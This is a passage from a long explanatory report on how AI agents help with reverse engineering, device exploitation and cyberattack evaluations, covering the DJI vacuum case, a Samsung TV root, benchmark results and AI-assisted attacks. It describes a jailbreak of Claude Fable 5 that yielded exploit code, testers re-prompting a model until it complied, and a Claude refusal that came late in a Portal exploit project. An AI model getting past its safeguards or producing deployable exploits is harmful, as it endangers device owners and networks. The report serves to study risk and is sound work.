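Attackers can also exploit the same flaw before and after its patch is released. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which at least two groups attacked before the patches came out in late July and three more attacked afterwards. The patches could still have protected the later victims.

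The security company Rapid7 found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities rose from 71 cases to 146 in 2025. Rapid7 sells products that help companies respond to such threats, and better detection could account for part of the increase. Still, its count and Mandiant's series both suggest that defenders have less time than they did a few years ago, however much of the change is due to AI.

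When somebody asks an AI company's model what a patch changed, an explanation often adds little risk, because a skilled attacker can probably get the answer elsewhere. Administrators also need that answer quickly. Helping to turn the same patch into a reliable exploit carries more risk. The danger lasts longest for routers and other devices whose owners seldom update the firmware, and for products whose makers have stopped issuing patches.

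## A robot vacuum and a television: owners' projects with AI help

People who study their own devices usually don't want to attack anyone, but a method that gives access to one device may also work on the same model in other homes. Two projects in early 2026 showed how this can happen when an AI agent, a model that runs programs and acts on the results, does much of the work. In one, a man who wanted to drive his robot vacuum accidentally found thousands of others. In the other, a security firm set out to take full control of a television.

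### One credential and 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his Romo, a robot vacuum made by the Chinese drone company DJI, with a PlayStation 5 controller for fun. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, according to The Verge's report of February 14, 2026, reposted in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. He extracted the private token that gave him access to his own vacuum's data and used the token in a homemade remote-control app.

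When the app connected, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded. Azdoufal said he could steer them, see and hear through their cameras and microphones, and watch them draw floor plans of the rooms they cleaned. He had tested the camera and microphone with a friend.

He showed The Verge his access on February 10. In nine minutes, his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Counting DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, he could reach over 10,000 devices. When the reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo, he could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. He also obtained an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

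He could not steer that vacuum or look through its camera, because DJI had already blocked this kind of access. He showed live video from his own Romo, though, without entering its security PIN. The evidence for the claim about strangers' cameras is therefore mostly his own account, although DJI later acknowledged that the fault could in theory have exposed live video.

About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that it had resolved the problem the previous week. It then admitted that its first patch, on February 8, had not reached every server and that it had completed a second on February 10. By the next morning, Azdoufal's program could no longer find any vacuums, including his own.

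DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, published on March 6, says that the company itself discovered the fault in late January and that two researchers reported it afterwards. Azdoufal doubts this, and nobody outside DJI can easily check it. The company also said it had found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. In February, it had said that nearly all the suspicious activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". That statement was about live video, so we can infer little from it about the floor plans and status messages from thousands of other homes.

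DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery and that Azdoufal showed The Verge the email about the payment. DJI fixed the PIN flaw by late February and promised wider changes within a month. DroneXL praised Azdoufal for reporting the problem and waiting, but he had told The Verge that he was posting about his findings as he went. He argued that following the bug bounty's rules would have left the flaw open longer. Coordinated disclosure would have required him to wait longer before posting, though The Verge withheld details of another serious flaw that DJI had not yet fixed.

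Wilmot (2026), in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*, reported that by the end of October DJI had added a privacy setting that lets a Romo work offline. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* describes it as a mode in which the vacuum processes everything locally and uploads no video or maps. This protects owners better than another patch would, because floor plans that are never uploaded can't leak from a server.

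### Claude's help and DJI's mistake

DJI's servers checked that Azdoufal's token was genuine but did not limit it to his own vacuum, so it also worked for other people's. DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the traffic between vacuums and servers, but this encryption only stops outsiders from reading messages in transit. The servers were sending readable messages to anyone who had logged in.

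Claude Code helped with the protocol and the app. If DJI had checked permissions properly, the same help would have produced an app that steered one vacuum. Going from understanding a product to reaching strangers' devices normally takes several stages of difficult work, but DJI's mistake removed them, so Azdoufal didn't have to write an exploit.

*Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (Popular Science) and *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) warn that AI coding tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit flaws. That is plausible, but this case is weak evidence for it because Azdoufal was already a software engineer, and nobody knows how long he would have needed without Claude. Attackers were also getting into robot vacuums before coding agents became common. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs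 vacuums and used them to chase pets and shout racist slurs.

AI has probably had a larger effect on how many people try. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in July that people could always reverse engineer devices in their homes, but that it was seldom worth the effort, especially since an update might break the result. With coding agents, both the first attempt and later repairs take little effort. Someone who would never have spent weeks making a game controller steer a vacuum may now spend an evening on it. More owners will therefore accidentally find faults like DJI's, and some will be less scrupulous than Azdoufal.

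An AI company could not have detected this fault from a request to control a vacuum with a gamepad. Refusing would have left Azdoufal without his app and thousands of households exposed until somebody else noticed the fault. The situation changed when devices he didn't own began to appear. An agent that reads its program's output could notice this, stop the connection and suggest reporting the fault, without judging the user's character.

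### Where the law draws the line

Azdoufal told The Verge that he had not broken any rules or "cracked" anything. Whether a court would agree depends on computer intrusion law, which is separate from copyright law. Guinchard, a legal scholar, writes that researchers in Europe and the United States face significant problems under criminal law when a company has not invited them to test its products.

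The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed their authorised access, and obtain information from it. Owners can authorise work on their own devices, but not access to the manufacturer's servers or a stranger's vacuum.

DJI had threatened a researcher under this law before. DroneXL recounts that in 2017 Kevin Finisterre found that the company had accidentally published the keys to its cloud storage, which held customers' passports and flight logs. DJI offered him $30,000, then sent him a confidentiality agreement that his lawyers considered extremely risky, along with a thinly veiled threat under the act. He turned down the money and published his account. The threat was serious partly because the law's limits were so unclear.

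The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law applies to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, described the test as whether the gates are up or down. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract or policy can count as a gate or only a technical barrier can.

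Under American law, Azdoufal could argue that the gates were up, because nothing technical stopped his token from reaching the other vacuums. A prosecutor could reply that anyone would understand DJI had issued the token for only one vacuum, and that failing to block access does not amount to permission. The prosecutor's argument is stronger for the demonstration than for the first connection, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent and Azdoufal did not expect thousands of other vacuums to respond the first time.

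In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research much as the copyright exemption for security research does, and it covers only people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. It also limits charges for exceeding authorised access to cases where code or configuration, not just a contract, separates the permitted areas from the forbidden ones.

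Azdoufal doesn't fit the definition perfectly. He started out wanting to play with his vacuum, and he later collected messages from thousands of strangers' devices to convince a journalist, when a few volunteers' vacuums might have been enough. But he reported the flaw and said he only wanted it fixed, so the policy would probably have protected him. Others can take only limited reassurance from the policy, because the department can change it and a company can still sue under the act.

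Spanish law applied to him more directly, since he lived in Barcelona. American law might also have applied, because it can cover people abroad who access computers in the United States, where DJI stored data from European vacuums. He does not appear to have been charged in either country.

Del-Real and Rodriguez Mesa (2022), in *From black to white*, explain that the Spanish offence carries a prison sentence of six months to two years. It applies only to someone who gets past security measures meant to keep them out, so accessing a system that has no such measures is not a crime. In their opinion, the same is true when the measures are inadequate. This would help Azdoufal, who used a valid token and did not have to get past any protection to reach the other vacuums. However, a court might not accept their view of inadequate measures. Spanish law as they described it also treated a single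 unauthorised entry as a complete offence, even if the person had good intentions, such as reporting a flaw.

A French case shows how a person's legal position can change once they realise that access to a system is meant to be restricted. A blogger known as Bluetouff used a Google search to find and download a government agency's internal documents, which a security bug had left open. A court acquitted him of unauthorised access (Lexing, 2014) but convicted him of remaining in the system and taking the files, because he had realised that the agency meant to restrict access. Spain's offence also covers staying in a system against the will of whoever is entitled to exclude the person. By similar reasoning, Azdoufal's safest legal course would have been to disconnect as soon as he understood what he was seeing.

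### Full control of a television

Many manufacturers lock their products, so owners may need an exploit to change their own devices. The security firm Calif, in partnership with OpenAI, tested how much of that work an AI agent could do. *Codex Hacked a Samsung TV* (Phan, 2026) describes how the firm had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, try to gain "root" access, or complete control of the TV's operating system.

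Before Codex started, Calif had broken into the television's web browser, so Codex could run commands on the television with the browser's limited rights. Codex also had the source code for the matching family of Samsung firmware, a second computer for preparing programs, and a ready-made way around Samsung's block on unapproved software.

Nobody told Codex which flaw to look for or how to exploit it. Codex searched the source code, chose a driver that the browser could reach, and found that the driver gave ordinary programs access they should not have had. It tested this finding on the television in small steps and then wrote an exploit that gave the browser root access.

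Calif's staff set the goal and insisted that Codex check each suspected flaw on the actual television. They supplied facts about the system and intervened when Codex went wrong. At one point the television froze, and at another Codex asked them to carry out steps it could do itself. Phan thought the attempt would have failed without this steering.

The experiment provides little numerical evidence about uplift, because Calif did not compare Codex with an expert working alone. Codex also had source code, which made the task easier than working from only a binary. Even so, it found a flaw and turned it into a working exploit without step-by-step instructions, which is some of the most skilled work in an attack. The experiment did not show that Codex could break into the television in the first place.

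An owner might want root access to remove advertisements or install other software, and American law has an exemption for jailbreaking smart televisions. But the flaw was in Samsung's driver, so the exploit should also work on other televisions with the same driver, once an attacker has a similar foothold in the browser. Writing a driver for a Wi-Fi chip creates no such danger for other owners of the chip. Phan published the exploit code with the account of the project and did not mention reporting the flaw to Samsung. If Samsung fixes the flaw, the fix will protect other households but also close this route for owners who want control of their own sets.

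### Replacing software without breaking in

Owners can often get what they want without defeating a device's security. In *You Bought It, They Bricked It*, Humphries describes using Codex to replace the program needed to manage Apple's discontinued AirPort routers. Apple was dropping the program from its 2026 operating systems, so owners would have had to keep an old computer or phone to change the settings on routers that still worked.

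Humphries first asked Codex to reconstruct Apple's program from its binary, but this was inefficient. He then recorded the program in use and had Codex match each action on the screen to the messages the program sent. Codex analysed the binary mainly to understand the encryption. It then wrote a replacement and compared the replacement's messages with those from Apple's program, revising the code whenever they differed. After about 870 rounds of testing, the replacement worked with six router models.

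Humphries estimates that someone repeating the project with his method would need four or five days of human work instead of months. If "months" means at least 40 working days, the method would cut the work at least eightfold. But nobody has timed a comparable project without AI, and the estimate leaves out the work of developing the method. Codex also needed supervision. It classed one version as equivalent to Apple's although the router rejected it, and Humphries had to reset some routers by hand after Codex's work on them. A few experiments made routers on his network advertise poorly secured Wi-Fi, so a mistake could have exposed the owner to attack.

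The replacement logs in to a router much as Apple's program does, so it does not give a stranger a way past the password. Humphries proposes limiting such work to devices whose owners have authorised it, preserving login protections, writing new code instead of distributing the maker's, and reporting any flaws found. These limits would suit an AirPort owner well, but they would not help someone whose device blocks all outside software, since that person has to bypass a protection to make any progress.

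Software developers also use agents for compatibility, much as Accolade's engineers used a decompiler. Rick Brewster, who develops the image editor Paint.NET, wanted it to run under Wine, a program that lets Windows software run on other systems. Wine's version of a Microsoft graphics library was too incomplete, so he had Claude write a substitute. In a September 2026 post quoted by Willison, Brewster said the project "would NEVER have happened" without Claude, but admitted that he could not possibly review all 180,000 lines. The substitute adds very little to an attacker's abilities, but this much unreviewed code may contain vulnerabilities.

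### Five devices in two weeks

Some owners now take devices apart just to find out what is inside. In *Everything I own, owned*, a security professional describes giving Claude Opus 5 the firmware of five devices on or near a desk. The work took two weeks of evenings, about 13 hours of Claude's time and 98 prompts, some of which were only instructions to continue.

| Device | Claude's working time | What the owner gained | What an attacker could do with the findings |
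|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 3.7 hours | A way to change the firmware | Record while the activity light stays off |
| Monitor | 1.2 hours | Control of display features from Linux, and the location of the code behind an annoying message | Install altered firmware |
| Microphone | 4.2 hours | Access to hidden sound settings | Make the mute light show the wrong state |
| Video capture device | 1.5 hours | A working firmware updater | Install altered firmware |
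| Wi-Fi lamp | 2.4 hours | A way to install firmware the maker had not signed | Do the same from anywhere on the Wi-Fi network |

Claude reverse-engineered the video capture device overnight, unsupervised. The owner tested the webcam and lamp changes on the real devices but had not yet risked altering the expensive monitor. All the manufacturers received the findings.

The same request led to the findings in both columns of the table. The owner asked Claude to document the firmware and the update process completely, including any checks against tampering, and those checks determine whether an owner or an attacker can install changes. To exploit the four devices connected by cable, an attacker would usually need control of the computer first. That makes the findings less dangerous, but switching off a webcam's light still removes a warning to the victim. The lamp is more exposed because anyone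 on the same network can reach it.

According to the account, people should now assume that any device attached to a computer could contain malicious firmware. Such attacks used to require a large investment for each model, which is why security specialists associated them with governments. Five devices from one desk can't show how common these weaknesses are, but they suggest that the difficulty of reading firmware no longer protects ordinary products much, at least from someone who has the device and a capable agent.

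### The abandoned Portal

Meta stopped supporting its Portal video-calling displays in late 2022. The PurrTol, an owner's project page, describes an attempt to turn one into a touchscreen toy for cats. The Portal accepted no outside software, so the owner and Claude spent 18 days looking for a way in. They investigated 24 known vulnerabilities and built a working exploit for the Portal's web browser. They still needed a second exploit to gain full control, and had found two unpatched flaws that they might be able to use for it.

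Claude also wasted 19 versions of an exploit on a flaw that had already been fixed, because it had trusted the date of the device's last listed security update. It later estimated that checking the software first would have taken less than 3% as much computing work. An agent that makes such mistakes can still help someone who is willing to keep testing. In this project, the owner ran the experiments and Claude revised its plans from the results.

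The browser exploit could start over Wi-Fi without anyone touching the screen, so it could also be used on another person's Portal. A finished chain of exploits might have given an attacker access to a camera and eight microphones in that person's home. The owner behind this project only wanted a cat toy, but the technical work was close to what an intruder would need.

On the eighteenth day, Claude refused to continue. There was a good reason to stop before the parts became one working tool, because a complete chain is much easier for an unskilled person to use. But Claude had already written the browser exploit, the most reusable part of its work, so the owner kept that and still had a locked Portal. A warning on the first day would have been more useful to the owner, and also to the hobbyists whose accounts were later restricted over similar projects.

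## Tests of what AI adds to low-level attack work

The Portal's owner could not know how far 18 days of work would have gone without Claude, because nobody tried the same project without it. A controlled trial can measure that difference, but researchers have run few. Most published tests give a model a task and record whether it succeeds, which shows what the model can do but not how much it adds to anyone's ability.

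### People with and without a model

The research organisation RAND ran a controlled trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. The attacks covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half the participants could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

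The models made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among more technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

A trial of this size can easily produce an 18-point rise by chance. For example, if 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about 30% finished overall, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 points either way. The trial therefore doesn't rule out uplift from the models. It could have missed an effect that would matter a great deal if thousands of novices had the same help.

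AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Half the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. So the trial measured the models with their safeguards on, and people using unrestricted versions might have done better.

The participants in the trial had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung.

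RAND published the trial in May 2026 and the follow-up in June, so the first result was out of date within a month. The follow-up had no control group, but the trial provides one for the harder attacks. People who almost always failed at those attacks in the trial could now succeed if they could install the agent. However, in at least one attempt, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target.

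Evidence about who gains most is mixed. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day contest. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams did worse. Contest teams usually choose their own tools, so the teams with AI may have differed from the others in other ways. RAND's figures weakly suggest the opposite pattern.

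A trial of reverse engineering alone could use the design in EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025). Its 24 experts and 24 novices each studied one program with a model's help and another without it, so each person served as their own comparison. The model could summarise functions, suggest function names and point out vulnerabilities. Repeating the study with current agents and real firmware would give AI companies much better evidence about requests from hobbyists and repairers than a test of complete attacks would.

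### Contest tasks and known flaws

Many tests of models working alone imitate "capture the flag" contests, in which a player breaks into a system built for the purpose and retrieves hidden text as proof. The AI Security Institute had 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The advanced ones cover reverse engineering, exploit development, attacks on encryption and unpacking disguised malware, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

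In April 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). These scores combine several skills, so they don't separately measure how well any of the models reverse-engineers software. The top two models are less than three points apart, which is too close to say with confidence which is better.

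Such tests are becoming too easy for the newest models. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview's official safety report, records perfect scores for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on Cybench, an older collection of contest tasks, so Cybench cannot show which of the two is more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed to a range of benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. Those results were weak evidence of equal ability wherever both models scored close to the maximum.

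CyberGym uses real open-source software instead of contest puzzles. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model must reproduce a known vulnerability. Mythos Preview succeeded on its first attempt in 83% of the tasks, Opus 4.6 in 67% and Opus 4.5 in 51%.

ExploitGym, a follow-on to CyberGym, tests the next step, which is turning a known flaw into an exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version with 869 flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and it gets credit only if it runs its own code on the target. ExploitBench uses 41 V8 flaws and also gives credit for partial progress.

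The table compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor. The figures in the first four rows come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. None of the results reflects the safeguards that the public encounters.

| Test | What the model starts with | What it must do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Source code, a known flaw and its patch | Gain increasing control of the program | 78.5% | 100% |
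| ExploitBench, recent flaws | The same for flaws disclosed in June–August 2026 | Run its own code | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a known flaw and an input that triggers it | Run its own code | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Source code of browser components | Find flaws and prove them | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Source code of software like OpenAI's internal systems | Find and exploit flaws | 4.5% | 45.5% |
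| SRE-Bench | A binary without source code | Complete six reverse engineering tasks | 55.8% | 88.0% |
| FrontierCyber | Real products with no planted flaw | Reach a set security objective | 15% | 38% |

Memorization probably contributed to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another published flaw and exploited that one. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and built the second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra's score fell to 39% on that version, though this may be partly because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. Its improvement over Sol is still real, because it more than tripled Sol's score on the new flaws and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the process.

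### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic runs an evaluation based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source programs. The model must find flaws and then exploit them with little human guidance. According to figures that Digg attributed to an Anthropic system card, Claude Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of the targets and the more restricted Mythos 5 in about 80%. But Opus 5 produced only 4 full exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

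Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presented this gap as deliberate. The company had not trained Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributed the model's skill at finding flaws to general improvement.

The number of working exploits a model produces depends on how many flaws it finds and what share of them it can exploit. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found almost the same number of flaws, so nearly all of the threefold difference in working exploits came from the share they could exploit. Someone who judged them only by their ability to find flaws would have considered them equally dangerous.

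Help with finding flaws adds risk mainly through people who are already skilled, while help with writing exploits adds risk through almost anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert team finds eight flaws a year and can exploit one in four, so it has two working exploits. A model that tripled the number of flaws found would give the team six, even if it wrote none of them. A novice who can't exploit anything gains nothing from a longer list of flaws, but could use a finished exploit immediately.

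Attackers can also skip the search for new flaws, because many organisations are slow to fix those that are already public. Sperisen and colleagues think novices will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already.

Defenders, unlike attackers, need to find every flaw they can, and they can often fix one without a reliable exploit. When a model is open to the public, help with exploitation therefore seems to add more risk than help with finding flaws, and restricting it hinders defenders less. The case for allowing help with finding flaws is weaker when the likely users are expert attackers.

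A company cannot assume that the gap will last. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results from FrontierCyber, the company's tests on real software and hardware. Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra solved some of its 86 by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws. In one case, it found a flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server.

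Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts got stronger results without directing Astra's research. They gave it the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained higher privileges in a hardened operating system in 12 hours. The results probably differ because of the set-ups as well as the targets, so Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't establish a limit on what it can do.

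### Binaries, firmware and drivers

Most of these tests provide source code, which makes them easier than the work of hobbyists and repairers, who often lack it. Attackers often lack it too. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) found that 46.5% of the 1,635 entries then in the US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities came from vendors that do not release source code.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) presents SRE-Bench, which was designed to test reverse engineering separately. The researchers wrote 19 programs from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training, and turned them into 262 binaries with different settings and protections. The work took more than 5,000 hours. In one type of task, the model has to work out a secret network protocol and write a program that uses it, much as Sammy Azdoufal did with his vacuum. Other tasks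 involve games, compressed files, malware and firmware.

With public safeguards on, Sol fully solved 31.5% of the binaries for which it produced a gradable result, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. Astra solved 82%, but it produced no gradable result for 81 of the 262 binaries, mostly because of refusals. If those count as failures, it solved 57%. With safeguards off and no spending limit, it solved 88% on the first attempt and 99.2% at least once in four attempts. The unrestricted runs also used different software, so safeguards may not explain the whole difference.

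None of Astra's public runs on games or firmware could be graded, and these runs account for 70 of the 81 missing results. The games were harmless dungeon adventures with hidden features to discover. Spence and colleagues worry that so many refusals make the model less useful for reverse engineering. Much of that loss would fall on people who modify old games or study their own devices.

Without safeguards, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 solved all six firmware binaries on every attempt. Solving one meant gaining progressively fuller control of a locked chip. The six came from only three programs, which averaged about 9,600 lines of code, roughly half the length of the others. The results support the impression from the five devices on one owner's desk that firmware no longer takes long to analyze, but they are weak evidence about larger or better protected products.

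Across all 262 binaries, the restricted model, Mythos 5.1, solved 53.9% on the first attempt, while Opus 5.5 solved 82.1%. These results predate Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)), so they don't show whether the newer version matches Opus 5.5.

None of these evaluations tests models on the same programs both with and without source code. Spence and colleagues argue that success with source code does not guarantee success with binaries, and Sol's scores are consistent with that view. But the tasks differ between tests, so the difference between two scores does not measure how much source code helps.

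A smaller experiment comes closer. Spence and colleagues changed about 200 lines of a widely available compression program and gave models only the binary. Sol and GPT-5.5 solved all eight versions, each of which took about ten minutes and cost $2 to $3. A newly written program of realistic size took them about an hour and a half and cost $24 to $31 per version, and GPT-5.5 solved only three of the eight. Having seen a program's public source code in training seems to help a model almost as much as having the code in front of it. This matters for routers and other devices whose firmware contains a lot of open-source software.

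Software makers can remove the function names from a binary and add protections against analysis. Removing the names lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71% but did not affect Astra's. Heavier protection nearly halved Sol's average score. Astra's score fell by almost nothing, but its spending per completed task rose by about 50%. Spence and colleagues also tested programs containing hidden requests that AI agents decline the work. Capable agents ignored the requests, which in one set-up helped an agent locate the protected code.

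SRE-Bench does not measure uplift because it does not compare AI with human specialists. Still, Astra averaged 18 minutes and $13.50 per binary in the public test, and a specialist would almost certainly charge far more. Astra did not always detect its own errors. On 69 binaries, some of its four unrestricted attempts succeeded and others failed. A person with the device can often check a result by trying it, whether they want to repair the device or attack it.

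None of these tests has a separate score for drivers. ExploitGym's 186 Linux kernel flaws come closest, because most Linux drivers run inside the kernel, but those tasks supply source code and reward exploits, so they don't show how much a model helps someone write a driver or understand one from its binary. Irregular gives one example from a real product with no planted flaw, in which Astra reverse-engineered parts of a phone's system software and found that an app allowed only to read text messages could change or delete them.

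### Networks with nobody defending them

Evaluators use simulated networks, or "cyber ranges", to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In "The Last Ones", one of the AI Security Institute's ranges, the attacker starts with access to a network of about 20 computers and must complete 32 steps. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. It reported that Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts.

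The institute then built a harder test, Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it represents a company network whose design had passed a security review, and its builders did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and Sol failed every time (EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)).

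The institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The institute had switched the model's safeguards off, and a set-up error gave it a head start. The test also had no security team to notice the attack and respond. Irregular's results suggest that this matters, because between Sol and Astra, average success rose from 85% to 100% on its smaller vulnerability and exploitation tasks, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. A company with a good security team might therefore stop an attack that succeeded in Zero Energy, but the lack of defenders in the test is less reassuring for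 a small organisation with nobody watching its network.

Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. But those results would be better evidence of real danger than another perfect score on an undefended network.

### Models without a supervisor

A test with safeguards off is realistic for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its restrictions. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with earlier closed models on 70 contest-style tasks and on the institute's cyber ranges. The better one, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. On the contest-style tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On the range "The Last Ones", which it did not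 finish, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, usually one involving reverse engineering. The testers repeated the request until it complied. A long run on a range cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Open-weight models may be further behind in reverse engineering. GLM-5.2 fully solved none of the 262 binaries in SRE-Bench. But GPT-5.5, released two months earlier, solved only ten, so the test was too hard to measure the gap between them well.

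If a gap of four to seven months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model could match its cyber skills between January and April 2027. The institute warns that its results do not predict whether open models will keep up with the latest jumps in capability. If they do keep up, a company's refusal to help will prevent less harm from then on.

### What attackers have used AI for

Documented attacks involve less reverse engineering than these tests might suggest. In January 2025, Google reported that state-backed groups used its Gemini model mainly for research, translation and help with code. Some Chinese groups also asked it to help reverse engineer a security product. Google did not find that Gemini had given attackers new capabilities.

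Later that year, attackers used agents for more of the work. Anthropic said in August that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November, it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude carried out most of the individual steps, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the group relied mostly on publicly available attack tools instead of developing its own.

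In these cases, AI seems to have saved the attackers effort more than it gave them new abilities, since they could probably have done much of the work themselves, but more slowly. The cases also predate the models that did best on exploits and binaries in 2026.

Such reports are likely to miss reverse engineering. An AI company sees only what its own customers do, and someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any company. Attackers also reverse-engineer their own copy of a product, often long before they approach a victim. Investigators can find the exploit on the victim's network without learning whether a person or a model worked out how to build it.

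## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models three days after their release. Officials feared that the publicly available model could help attackers. Anthropic replied that weaker models could already do everything that model had been found doing. The dispute was therefore about how much risk the model added beyond that of existing models, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure this.

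### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate automated systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

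That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

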